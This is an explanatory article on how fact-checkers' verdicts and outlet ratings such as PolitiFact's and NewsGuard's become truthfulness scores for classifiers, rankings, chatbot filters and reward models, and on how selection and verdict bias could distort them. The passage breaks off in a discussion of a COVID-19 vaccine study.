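# Bias in fact-checking labels used to score web content for truthfulness

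## How human verdicts become truthfulness scores

A truthfulness score is a number that a computer system gives a web page, claim or chatbot answer to show how likely it is to be true or reliable. Search engines, social networks, advertisers and AI developers can use these scores to decide which pages to show, where to place adverts and which answers a model should learn to give. Many scores are based on human judgements. Some of these judgements are verdicts, which are fact-checkers' published ratings of individual claims, such as "false" or "mostly true". Others are outlet ratings, which grade the reliability of a whole publisher or web domain.

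Either kind of judgement becomes a label when someone stores it as data and uses it to train, test or feed an automated system. Labellers, the people who produce these labels, include fact-checkers, outlet analysts, content moderators, crowd workers and the people whom AI companies pay to compare chatbot answers. Critics, many of them American conservatives, say that labellers lean left. If they do, that lean could carry over into every score based on their labels.

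### How fact-checkers reach a verdict

In *FACTors*, a dataset of 118,112 fact-checked claims from 39 organisations, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) divide fact-checking into three steps: finding a claim that needs investigation, gathering evidence, and judging the claim against that evidence.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, publishes its rules for each step. Its journalists choose claims by asking whether a statement may leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant, whether other people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would hear it and wonder if it was true. They skip obvious slips of the tongue. These questions make sense for a newsroom, but they select claims that struck somebody as doubtful, so the collection is far from a random sample of what politicians say. For each chosen claim, the reporter conducts on-the-record interviews and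 publishes a list of sources with the article.

The verdict goes on a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter. WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), from a North Carolina broadcaster that worked with PolitiFact, sets out the upper half of the scale, and PolitiFact's methodology defines the rest in the same style:

- True: accurate, with nothing significant missing.
- Mostly True: accurate, but in need of clarification or more information.
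- Half True: partly accurate, but missing important details or out of context.
- Mostly False: some element of truth, but silent on critical facts.
- False: not accurate.
- Pants on Fire: not accurate, and ridiculous as well.

Neighbouring ratings differ largely in how much the missing context matters, and careful people can disagree about that, so PolitiFact has several people decide. In *Behind the Meter*, Adair (2007) described a reporter recommending a rating and two or three editors or senior reporters settling it together by phone. Under the later methodology, three editors vote and two votes are enough. The published verdict doesn't show whether the vote was unanimous, so a developer who downloads the verdicts cannot tell which ones were close calls.

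### How analysts grade an outlet

NewsGuard, an American company whose ratings are the subject of a legal dispute, grades websites on nine criteria. The points below are from its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, which it last updated on 14 April 2026.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
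| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including possible conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical information | 5 |

NewsGuard marks each criterion as pass or fail, so a site gets all the points for it or none. A site also gets the points when analysts decide that a criterion does not apply, as with advertising labels on a site that carries no adverts. NewsGuard concedes that all-or-nothing scoring can be less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable across thousands of sites. A total of 100 earns the level "High Credibility", 75 to 99 "Generally Credible" and 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions". The company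 advises caution for sites below 60 and "maximum caution" for those below 40.

Sites with the same NewsGuard total can differ in how truthful they are. A site that fails the criterion on false content may also fail the one on responsible reporting, because NewsGuard lists the first failure as a possible reason for the second. If it fails both and passes everything else, it scores 60 points. A site that passes both but publishes no corrections, mixes news with opinion, hides its owner and does not label its adverts also scores 60. A system that imports only the total will treat the two sites as equally reliable, although only the first has a record of publishing falsehoods at a significant level. NewsGuard also supplies the grades on each criterion, which would distinguish the two sites.

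An analyst drafts each rating, and NewsGuard contacts the publisher for comment before publishing a failing mark. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives then review the draft. NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical, arguing that there is no liberal or conservative way to have a transparent process for corrections. This is a good argument about corrections and advert labels, but a weaker one about the 22-point criterion, for which the analyst must decide which claims are false, which are "egregiously misleading" and how many are too many. These decisions are much like a fact-checker's, and political disagreement can affect them in the same way.

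### How labels enter machines

The most direct way to turn human verdicts into scores is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort items from examples people have already sorted. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) describes one that the company ran in the United States. It combined signals such as whether the Page sharing a post had spread a lot of false news and whether comments expressed disbelief, compared the post with past examples of false news, and estimated how likely an outside fact-checker was to call it false.

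A classifier's truthfulness score predicts how fact-checkers would rule. If they ruled more harshly on one side, a classifier that predicted their verdicts perfectly would reproduce that harshness, and testing it against more of their verdicts would not reveal the problem.

Labels can also feed a ranking system directly. Facebook said in *Hard Questions* (2018) that it reduced the distribution of any story that fact-checkers rated false. Advertisers use outlet ratings in a similar way. NewsGuard's *Report March 2026* (2026) describes BrandGuard, a service that lets brands steer their adverts towards or away from sites according to NewsGuard's grades. A low grade can therefore cost a publisher advertising revenue.

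Domain grades can also affect chatbots that search the web before answering. A developer can add a retrieval filter that demotes or removes pages from low-graded domains before the language model reads the search results. Users have no way of knowing which pages the filter removed.

NewsGuard sells the data for such a filter. It takes no fees from the sites it rates, and its income comes from licence fees paid by platforms, advertising agencies, governments, researchers, AI companies and others. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the grades cover more than 35,000 sources, and customers can get them through a web dashboard, an API (which lets one program request data from another) or a continuous data stream. A licence alone does not show whether an AI company uses the data for filtering, for training or only for internal checks.

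Fact-checking labels are also used in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for testing models. When a benchmark treats fact-checkers' verdicts as the correct answers, a model scores points for agreeing with them even when they are wrong. NewsGuard also runs its own tests, and in 2025 it published eight audits of leading chatbots while it had AI companies as customers.

Labels reach deepest into an AI system through reward models, which are automatic graders that developers use to train language models. Developers first collect preference data, which are records of which of two AI answers a person judged better, and train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. In a common design, the gap between the two scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero means a 50% chance, and a gap of one means about 73%. The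 language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Developers can also train a reward model on answers marked true or false, and published fact-checks are a convenient source of these. The reward model will apply any pattern it learns from them to every answer it scores, including answers about subjects no fact-checker has examined.

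### Where bias can enter

Bias can enter this process at four points: when raters choose claims or outlets, when they judge them, when their verdicts are converted into numbers, and when an outlet's grade is applied to all its pages.

Selection bias is distortion caused by how labellers choose which claims or outlets to check. For example, Party A and Party B might each make 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and a fact-checker might check 60 of Party A's false claims but only 20 of Party B's. Even if every verdict is correct, Party A will have three times as many "false" labels.

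Platform rules can also affect which claims get rated. Meta, Facebook's parent company, does not let fact-checkers in its partner programme rate claims by politicians, a category that includes candidates, office holders, many senior appointees, parties and party leaders. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists*, which draws on 20 interviews with fact-checkers in the European Union, found that they widely object to this rule. One complained that users with small audiences get checked while a politician can spread disinformation with no prospect of the platform sanctioning them. Many of their organisations check politicians anyway, on their own websites. A classifier trained on the websites' verdicts would therefore learn from ratings of politicians' claims, which Meta's labels exclude.

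The programme was also lopsided in that it focused on claims the evidence showed to be clearly misleading or false, according to PolitiFact, which took part in it. This focus suits a platform that wants to slow down hoaxes, but it makes the verdicts a poor basis for estimating how often anyone tells the truth.

Verdict bias means judging equally accurate claims differently because of who made them or which side they help. For example, two senators might quote the same correct unemployment figure and leave out the same context, but one gets a rating of Mostly True and the other gets Half True.

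A base-rate difference is a real difference between groups in how often they make or share false claims, not a bias. If 20% of Party A's claims and 10% of Party B's are false, a fair fact-checker who samples at random will give Party A about twice as many "false" verdicts. But a count of verdicts alone can look the same in all three cases.

The way a developer converts verdicts into numbers can reverse a comparison between two speakers, even when the verdicts stay the same. For example, one speaker, Smith, might have ten Half True verdicts, and another, Jones, five True and five False. If the developer numbers the Truth-O-Meter from 0 for Pants on Fire to 5 for True, both average 3. If the developer uses only two classes, true and false, Jones scores 50%, while Smith scores 100% if Half True counts as true and 0% if it counts as false.

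Researchers routinely reduce fact-checkers' ratings to a few classes. Altuncu and colleagues list one dataset that reduced the ratings of eight organisations to true, false and a mixed class, and a Chinese dataset that reduced the ratings of 14 organisations to "real" and "fake". When several fact-checkers have judged the same claim, developers typically take a simple majority vote, which treats all of them as equally careful and free of political bias.

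An outlet rating applies one score to everything a site publishes. NewsGuard's browser extension shows a site's score next to its links in search results and on social media, so if a site scores 60, that number appears beside both an accurate football report and a false story about vaccines. In 2018, Facebook extended fact-checkers' labels further, to Pages they might not have reviewed. It began using machine learning to predict which Pages were likely to spread financially motivated misinformation, based on their similarity to Pages that fact-checkers had already identified (Poynter, 2018).

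### What is in use at the end of 2026

PolitiFact still rates claims on its six-step scale, and NewsGuard still licenses its grades. The large platforms have pulled back.

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said that fact-checkers, like other experts, have their own biases, which had shown in what some of them chose to check and how. He was in effect alleging both selection bias and verdict bias. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*, citing unnamed sources and an internal document, reported that the company had gone further and told its American ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation at all. Meta had found in its own analyses that its classifiers could cut the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%.

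The programme still runs outside the United States, though perhaps not for long. On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes, in which ordinary users add context to misleading posts, in 16 Spanish-speaking countries of Latin America. It hopes the notes will make paid fact-checkers unnecessary there, but has set no date. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions objected that the notes cannot adequately replace fact-checking and often rely on fact-checks themselves. If so, fact-checkers' verdicts would remain in the system after Meta dropped the programme, but would be harder to trace. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, also found that notes on Instagram reached just 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking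 site had debunked.

Google has also removed fact-check labels from its search results. For about ten years, fact-checkers had added code called ClaimReview to their articles, which let Google show the claim and the verdict under the link. Google (2025) announced in June 2025 that it would phase out the display, saying that people seldom used it and that it no longer added significant value, and confirmed in September that it had done so. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, complains in *The web just got a little harder to trust* that searchers now get a generic result without the conclusion. Google says its ranking of pages did not change.

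Machines can still read the labels. Poynter (2025) reported that more than 250,000 fact-checks had ClaimReview code and that some fact-checkers were using the code to give cues to chatbots. Google's *Fact Check Tools API* still offers developers the same fact-checks that the company's public fact-check search tool covers.

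## What a lopsided set of fact-checks can and cannot prove

Between January 2009 and January 2013, Barack Obama's first term as president, PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and about 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69% of the Republican statements Half True or worse, compared with 56% of the Democratic ones. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, took these counts from a public dataset and used an OpenAI model to assign speakers to parties. They counted Half True as false, which raises both shares.

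According to the writer Mark Hemingway, PolitiFact's readers must believe either that Republicans lie more than three times as often as Democrats or that PolitiFact is, at a minimum, engaging in a lot of selection bias. The counts cannot show which is true, and they would fit a mixture of the two just as well.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose for now that every verdict is correct. The share of "false" verdicts in a party's record then depends on three numbers: q, the proportion of the party's claims that are false; f, the chance that the fact-checker picks a given false claim to check; and t, the chance that it picks a given true one.

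False share among checked claims = qf / (qf + (1 − q)t)

The share of a speaker's checked claims that are false matches the share among all their claims only if fact-checkers are equally likely to check a false claim and a true one. Fact-checkers look for doubtful claims, so they will normally check false claims at a higher rate, and the record will make every speaker look less truthful than they are. The record could still rank the parties correctly if the rates for checking false and true claims were the same for both parties. But outsiders cannot check whether they were, because fact-checkers don't publish the claims they passed over.

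In the example below, the same record comes out of two very different worlds.

| | False claims | True claims | False claims the checker picks | True claims the checker picks | False share of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, Party A | 200 | 800 | 100 (50%) | 80 (10%) | 56% |
| World 1, Party B | 200 | 800 | 50 (25%) | 80 (10%) | 38% |
| World 2, Party A | 400 | 800 | 100 (25%) | 80 (10%) | 56% |
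| World 2, Party B | 200 | 800 | 50 (25%) | 80 (10%) | 38% |

In World 1, the parties are equally truthful, but the checker is twice as likely to pick a false claim if it comes from Party A. In World 2, the checker treats the parties alike, but Party A makes twice as many false claims. Both worlds produce the same record of fact-checks, and ten times as many checks of the same kind would not help tell them apart.

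Verdict bias is a third possibility. If the checker picked 80 false and 100 true claims from Party A and wrongly marked 20 of the true ones false, the record would again show 100 false and 80 true.

The formula is still useful for working out how much bias or how large a base-rate difference it would take to produce a given gap. It is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the number of false claims for each true one:

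Odds in the record = q/(1 − q) × f/t

Among the claims PolitiFact checked, the odds of a false rating were about 2.2 for Republicans and 1.3 for Democrats, so the Republican odds were about 1.75 times as high. Uneven selection or a difference in how often the parties made false claims could plausibly explain this gap. If both parties made false claims equally often, PolitiFact must have favored false claims over true ones 1.75 times as strongly when choosing which Republican claims to check. If it selected claims from both parties in the same way and 20% of Democratic claims were false, then about 30% of Republican claims were.

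Telling them apart requires counting the claims that nobody checked. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, came close to doing this in Italy. They collected every statement that the main news agencies carried from a sample of members of parliament, and used a classifier to find the verifiable ones. Pagella Politica, the country's leading political fact-checking organisation, then identified which of those were incorrect. In this sample and two related ones, 86 politicians made 62,918 statements. Only 2,257 were verifiable, and 448 of those, about 20%, were incorrect. A count like this estimates q directly, which removes most of the selection problem but not verdict bias, because a fact-checker still decides what is incorrect.

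### A game between politicians and a fact-checker

The formula treats each party's false rate as fixed. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois drop that assumption. They ask what politicians would do if they knew that somebody might check them, and whether the resulting record would reveal what the fact-checker wanted. Their model is a game with two politicians, whom it is easiest to think of as a Democrat and a Republican, one fact-checker and a mass of identical voters. It runs as follows:

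1. Chance decides who has a true fact to support her side of an issue. It may be the Democrat, the Republican or both, but never neither.
2. Each politician speaks. One who has a true fact reports it. One who lacks a true fact either admits this or invents a false one.
3. If both report a fact, the fact-checker picks one of them and reveals whether her fact is true.
4. Voters elect one of the two, partly on the facts and partly because of a random swing in popularity.

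Winning the election is worth 1 to a politician. If the fact-checker exposes her, she loses the election and incurs a "shame cost", which represents longer-term damage to her reputation. Voters gain 1 if the winner has a true fact. A neutral "lie-seeking" fact-checker gains 1 for exposing a false fact from either side and nothing for confirming a true one.

A politician without a true fact is therefore sure to lose if she admits it, because the other side has one, but she might win by inventing a fact if the checker chooses to check her opponent instead.

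When a checker is trying to catch lies, the only stable outcome is one where both politicians' reports are equally likely to be false. Suppose the Republican's reports were more likely to be false. The checker would pick her every time, and she would stop inventing facts because she would be certain to be exposed, while the Democrat could invent them freely. The checker would then do better to switch to the Democrat. A neutral checker therefore ends up finding the same share of false reports on both sides, even if the Republican lacks a true fact more often, because she then invents facts less often when she has no true one to report.

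The two parties' false shares can be equal even if one party is checked more often. If the shame penalty is small, the checker cannot restrain both politicians however it divides its attention, so it concentrates on the one who more often lacks a true fact. A neutral checker in this game could therefore publish far more checks of Republicans, but it could not produce the gap between false shares of 69% and 56%.

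Two kinds of biased checker could produce a lopsided set of fact-checks. The first has a mild bias against Democrats. It wants to expose falsehoods from both parties but gains more from exposing a Democratic one. If a Democratic falsehood is worth twice as much to the checker, it will keep checking Republicans only if their reports are false twice as often. The party it is keener to catch therefore ends up with the better record. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois suggest an innocent motive for this bias. Readers of fact-checks lean left and probably hear more from Democrats, so a checker that wanted to correct its readers' beliefs might put Democratic falsehoods first.

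The second kind of fact-checker is strongly biased towards Democrats. It gains from exposing Republican falsehoods and from confirming Democratic truths, so it will prefer to check Republicans only if they invent facts fairly often.

The results below apply the paper's formulas to one set of values. The Republican lacks a true fact on 60% of issues, the Democrat lacks one on 20%, and the shame cost is 0.1, a tenth of the value of winning. The mildly biased checker gains 2 from a Democratic falsehood and 1 from a Republican one. The strongly biased checker gains 1 from a Republican falsehood and 0.6 from a Democratic truth.

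| Fact-checker | Share of checks on the Republican | Republican false share | Democratic false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 71% | 33% | 33% |
| Mild bias against Democrats | 63% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong bias towards Democrats | 67% | 43% | 29% |

Both biased checkers reproduce the pattern in PolitiFact's record, which has more checks of Republicans than of Democrats and a higher share of false ratings for Republicans. A mild bias against Republicans would not reproduce it, because Republicans would then have the lower share of false ratings. A strong bias towards Republicans could not produce both features. The paper's main contribution to the debate is therefore to show that a record that looks unfair to Republicans could come from a checker who was keener to catch Democrats.

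Under Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's own conditions, the strong-bias explanation works only if Republicans lack true facts more often than Democrats do, although they say it also works if Democrats lack them as often or more often. If each side lacks a true fact on 30% of issues, for example, the checker's gain from confirming a Democratic truth would have to be above 0.43 for Republicans to have the higher false share, but below 0.43 for the checker to look at Republicans at all. So both of the paper's explanations require a difference in base rates, even though Andreottola and Louis-Sidois argue that such a difference cannot explain the record by itself.

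Unequal attention can help voters in this game. If the shame cost is small, voters do best when the checker concentrates on the politician who more often lacks a true fact, watching her just closely enough to stop her from inventing one. But then the more heavily checked party would receive no verdicts of "false", which is very different from PolitiFact's record.

### Whether the assumptions hold

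The equal-shares result depends on politicians changing what they say because of fact-checkers, and there is some evidence that they do. *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) reports an experiment on 1,169 state legislators in nine American states before the November 2012 election, within the period of the PolitiFact counts. About a third of the legislators were sent three rounds of letters warning that a bad rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election, with two examples of Pants on Fire verdicts. The others received either a neutral letter about a study of accuracy or nothing.

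During the campaign, PolitiFact or somebody in the press questioned the accuracy of claims by 1.3% of the legislators who had received warning letters and 2.8% of the rest. For bad PolitiFact ratings alone, the figures were 1.0% and 1.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison rests on only 27 legislators whose claims drew criticism. It also tests the effect of a warning letter, which politicians do not normally get, on people who receive little press coverage. National politicians may care less about fact-checks. Nyhan and Reifler quote a presidential candidate's pollster who said the campaign would not be "dictated by fact checkers".

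In the Italian experiment, Mattozzi and colleagues tested real fact-checks for ten weeks in 2021. Each week they randomly chose one politician from those in a group of 55 who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and Pagella Politica published a check of one of that politician's incorrect statements. The ten politicians it checked later made fewer incorrect statements than the others, by more than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks.

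This supports the idea behind the game but falls well short of what the equal-shares result requires, which is a response large enough to cancel any difference between the parties. If politicians respond only partly, some of a base-rate difference will remain even under a neutral checker. The Italian politicians also responded in a way the game does not allow. A politician in the game who has no true fact can only admit it or invent one, while a real politician can also be vague. The Italian politicians made fewer statements overall and no more correct ones than before, and a larger proportion of what they said was unverifiable.

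Andreottola and Louis-Sidois consider whether exposure might hurt one side less than the other. This does not change their result, because a neutral checker cares only about which report is more likely to be false. They also model a politician who benefits from exposure, perhaps because her supporters like the fight, and still do not get PolitiFact's pattern.

A more serious problem is that the checker in the game knows only which politician is speaking. Real fact-checkers read the claims and can see that some look much more doubtful than others. Suppose a neutral checker picks every claim that seems to have at least a 50% chance of being false. Among the Republican claims it finds 100 with a 90% chance and 100 with a 50% chance. Among the Democratic claims it finds 15 with a 90% chance and 85 with a 50% chance. It will publish twice as many checks of Republicans and find about 70% of their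 claims false, against 56% for Democrats. Those figures are very close to PolitiFact's, even though the checker applies the same rule to both parties. A neutral checker looking for lies must use the same cutoff for both parties, but the average chance of falsehood among the claims above that cutoff can still differ.

Fact-checkers may also have motives that the game leaves out. Pagella Politica says it tries not to focus too much on one politician or party, and Mattozzi and colleagues warn that fact-checkers sometimes avoid checking the same party repeatedly so they don't look biased. An organisation with this policy is neither a pure lie-seeker nor either type of biased checker, and its record could understate a real difference between parties. The number of checks also depends on how much each party says. In 2011 and 2012 the Republicans had a long contest for their presidential nomination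 and the Democrats did not, which gave PolitiFact more Republican claims to choose from.

The assumption that at least one side always has a true fact is easier to test. If both politicians report a fact and at least one fact is true, then at most one is false, so the two false shares on any issue cannot add up to more than 100%. PolitiFact's add up to 125%. The paper counts Half True as false, which is probably part of the reason. Under that definition, though, its model can explain which side has the larger false share, but not how large the two shares are.

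Andreottola and Louis-Sidois defend the assumption by arguing that an issue on which neither side had a true fact would probably drop out of public debate. That seems optimistic, because two candidates can easily misstate the same budget in opposite directions, and PolitiFact checks individual statements whether or not an opponent has replied with a fact. In an appendix, Andreottola and Louis-Sidois let chance decide separately whether each politician has a true fact, so both can lack one. A neutral checker still cannot produce PolitiFact's pattern in that version. When they assume instead that at most one side has a true fact, there is an equilibrium in which neither politician invents a fact.

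The draft of 3 March 2025 appears to be the latest public version of the paper. JKU, the university in Linz where Andreottola works, lists an invited talk on it in June 2025 but no journal publication.

### What counts as a claim, and what counts as a fact

In Andreottola and Louis-Sidois's game-theoretic model, the fact-checker chooses whom to check but does not control the verdict. They justify this assumption by citing the guidelines that fact-checkers follow and studies in which different fact-checkers agreed about the same claim. Because the model assumes that verdicts are unbiased, it cannot be used to detect bias in them.

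Political scientists and media scholars had earlier disputed whether that assumption is safe. Uscinski and Butler (2013) argued in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers make subjective choices about what to check, treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions about events that have not happened yet. They attributed these habits to a belief that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. They wrote that a fact-checker who believes this will see any politician who disagrees with the checker's understanding of the facts as more or less a liar.

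How a fact-checker divides a combined statement affects the counts. Suppose a governor says that unemployment fell, that wages rose, and that her tax cut caused both. A fact-checker who accepts the first two claims and rejects the third could publish a single Half True, or two verdicts of True and one of False. If Half True counts as false, the governor's false share is 100% in the first case and 33% in the second. A fact-checker who split up one party's statements more often than the other's could therefore create a gap between the parties' false shares, even if every verdict was defensible.

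*Checking the Fact Checkers*, by the economist Friedman, describes a Fox News guest who said that real wages had been flat for 40 years because of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. PunditFact, a branch of PolitiFact that rates commentators, found the part about flat wages largely correct. It rated the whole statement Mostly False because the economists it consulted did not blame the central bank for the long-term trend. Friedman objects that macroeconomics is too unsettled for anyone to call such a claim true or false. Whether or not he is right, the Mostly False label covers a statement about wages that PunditFact largely accepted.

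Friedman also accuses fact-checkers of reading some statements generously and others strictly. PunditFact rated Mostly True a commentator's claim that the people who wanted to impeach Obama were all white, all older and all on the far right of the Republican Party. Yet the polling it cited showed that about a third of the public wanted impeachment, including about 17% of non-white people. Friedman thinks PunditFact rated a weaker claim, that such people were more likely than others to want impeachment. But when the Fox host Lou Dobbs blamed black unemployment in Ferguson, Missouri, on the policies of the state, the local community and the president, PunditFact said he had claimed that Obama's failure to create jobs was the cause, and rated that claim false.

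If Friedman's account of these cases is fair, they are examples of verdict bias. But he selected them himself, so, like the records he criticises, they cannot show how often verdict bias occurs. Friedman says that most of the fact-checks he read were true and uncontroversial, such as corrections to wrongly captioned photographs, and that the problems arose in the rare ones on politically divisive subjects.

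Another of his examples shows that a verdict can go out of date. In September 2020 PolitiFact called the claim that the coronavirus came from a laboratory in Wuhan a debunked conspiracy theory. It withdrew the article in May 2021 because its expert sources had asserted that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that assertion had become "more widely disputed". PolitiFact said that it now considered the laboratory claim unsupported and in dispute. A dataset copied between those dates would still contain the old label.

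Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler generalised too far and did not back some of their anecdotes with numbers. She presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as people practise unambiguous deception. Her complaint about anecdotes is fair, and it applies to Friedman too. Her argument from consistency is weaker. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases rather than because they all have access to the truth.

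Uscinski is right on this point. Careful, unbiased fact-checkers will usually agree, but so will fact-checkers who all lean the same way. High agreement is therefore good evidence against carelessness and eccentric verdicts, but poor evidence against a shared lean. It is no evidence about how checkers select claims, because it can be measured only on claims that both of them picked. Fact-checkers also do not all lean the same way. *Both Judge and Party?* (Louis-Sidois, 2025) found that the political content of six French fact-checkers differed in line with the slant of the media outlets they belonged to.

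Uscinski also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and claims that nobody can verify yet or that experts still dispute. When a fact-checker rates a prediction that a bill will destroy a million jobs, they can only compare it with current forecasts. Claims about the causes of economic and social trends have a similar problem, as the dispute over the Federal Reserve shows. Amazeen's defence is much more convincing for a misquoted speech or an invented statistic, where a reporter can look up the answer.

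Developers can split combined statements and remove predictions and disputed causal claims before training a classifier. They would have to read the statements to find these, because PolitiFact rates all of these kinds of statement on the same six-step scale. A "False" for an invented statistic looks the same in the data as a "False" for a theory about wages.

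## Whether a page can be judged by its publisher

Rating a whole outlet avoids some of these difficulties, because the analyst does not have to split up every statement or decide how to treat each prediction. But every page on the site then gets the same score, including pages that no analyst has read. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses NewsGuard's scores to study misinformation in tweets, acknowledges that the scores measure the credibility of a source and not the accuracy of its articles.

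Scoring a page by its publisher produces some errors, and how much they matter depends on what the score is for. A platform sorting millions of links can tolerate errors that would be unfair in a warning label on a single article.

### Why the publisher counts as evidence

Nearly everything readers know about distant events comes from what other people tell them, which philosophers call testimony. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) applies the philosopher Gloria Origgi's idea of epistemic trust to websites. People need this kind of trust when they have to rely on a source that knows something they do not. On one account of it, people assess a source rationally before they believe it. They can't do so by checking the claim itself, since anyone able to check it would not need the source. The obvious alternative is to judge the source by its past accuracy.

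A track record is useful only if accuracy persists, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Credibility-based Fake News Detection* (2019) looked at 69 authors who had each written at least two articles in a collection of true and fake news, and found that only 11 had written both kinds. But these authors averaged fewer than three articles each, so most had little chance to switch. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (2017) examined websites instead. Its researchers hand-checked articles, starting with a random sample of 50, from sites that journalists and fact-checking organisations had flagged as sources of misinformation. They could verify fewer than 15% of the articles that made any factual claim.

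Rating outlets also takes far less work than checking pages. In *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19*, Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2020) analysed nearly 600 million posts about health, which contained 169 million links to more than 760,000 domains, far more than any team of fact-checkers could read. But ratings for 16,614 of the domains, about 2%, covered 48% of the links that led outside the platforms.

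An outlet can be rated before a story breaks. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) points out that when a system first decides whether to recommend a new tweet, nobody has yet ruled on its claim. But the site it links to may have had a rating for years. A publisher's history is also hard to fake. A propagandist can reword an article until a classifier accepts it, but would need a new domain to escape a bad rating. *Friends as Sensors* gives the manipulation of article classifiers as one reason for using domain ratings.

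Ratings of a publisher's practices may also be easier to defend politically, as NewsGuard argues. NewsGuard's criteria on corrections, ownership, advert labels, management and authors mostly rate practices, and together they are worth 37.5 of its 100 points. However, a dishonest publisher can meet most of them with a well-written "About" page, so they are better evidence of openness than of truth.

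### A worked example

Suppose that 20% of outlet L's articles are false, compared with 2% of outlet H's, and that H has 50 times as many readers. Suppose also that readers are equally likely to open true and false articles.

| | Outlet L | Outlet H |
|---|---|---|
| Share of articles that are false | 20% | 2% |
| Total views | 1 million | 50 million |
| Views of false articles | 200,000 | 1 million |
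| Views of true articles | 800,000 | 49 million |
| True views lost for each false view removed, if a platform hides the outlet | 4 | 49 |

A platform that labels everything from L as false will be wrong about 80% of L's articles. It will also miss about 83% of the views of false articles, because H accounts for 1 million of the 1.2 million. H accounts for more than half of such views whenever its audience is more than ten times the size of L's.

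By the same numbers, a page from L is ten times as likely to be false as a page from H, so outlet ratings are useful to a reader who knows nothing else about either page. Hiding L would also reduce falsehood much more efficiently than hiding H, since it would hide four true views for each false one instead of 49. So L deserves a lower ranking than H, but a platform that dealt only with outlets like L would leave most readers' exposure to false articles unchanged.

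The example counts every false article as equally bad. If L makes up cancer cures while H gets dates wrong, L could easily do more damage. The two would do equal damage in total if each view of L's false articles were five times as harmful as a view of H's. Intent also matters, because an outlet that makes honest mistakes will probably correct them, while one that fabricates stories has no reason to. Fabricated stories are also a better guide than honest mistakes to what an outlet will publish next.

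Readers may also prefer some articles to others. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) took the 25 most recent articles from each of 20 mainstream and 20 misinformation sites and compared how accurate people thought the headlines were with how much engagement the articles got. On misinformation sites, headlines people thought less accurate got more engagement, while the reverse was true on mainstream sites. If L's false articles got twice as many views as its true ones, they would make up a third of its traffic instead of a fifth, and H's share of all false views would fall from 83% to 75%. Counting articles can therefore understate how much falsehood a bad outlet's readers see.

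### How much articles vary within an outlet

The 20% figure for outlet L is close to what Broniatowski and colleagues found. They read 3,000 posts by hand and found false claims in 24% of those that linked to sources rated "not credible" and in about 7% of the rest. They were testing the common assumption that "fakeness" belongs to the publisher rather than the story, and concluded that this assumption may lead people to overestimate how much false content is online.

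This seems to conflict with the finding that fewer than 15% of articles from flagged sites could be verified. However, the two studies used different samples of sites and measured different things. An unverifiable article is not necessarily false, and plenty of what low-rated sites publish is opinion, insinuation or claims that cannot be settled. Such an article would count against the site in the study with the 15% finding, but not in the other.

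The best defence of outlet ratings is therefore that a low grade means "do not rely on this without checking" and never "this is false". The grade on L's true articles is then not an error, because a reader would have been right to check them. ScienceUpFirst, a science communication project, summarises research on NewsGuard that similarly cautions researchers against assuming that everything on an "untrustworthy" site is inaccurate. But the defence fails once a developer converts the grades into training labels of true and false, or a study counts every link to a low-rated site as misinformation. *False memories to fake news* (2026), a history of the term "misinformation", finds that studies often count links this way, and calls it an oversimplification.

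Variation also matters for highly rated publishers. *The Game Theory of Fake News* found that perceived accuracy varied widely among headlines from mainstream sites as well as misinformation sites, although the mainstream average was higher.

### Misleading stories from reputable outlets

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much different kinds of Facebook content discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. They defined a story's impact as its persuasive effect multiplied by the number of people who saw it, and measured the two parts separately:

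1. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine-related stories in randomised experiments and recorded how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated.
2. Another group rated the headlines. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine was harmful reliably predicted its effect.
3. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook from January to March 2021.
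4. They combined each prediction with Facebook's data on how many users had seen the link.

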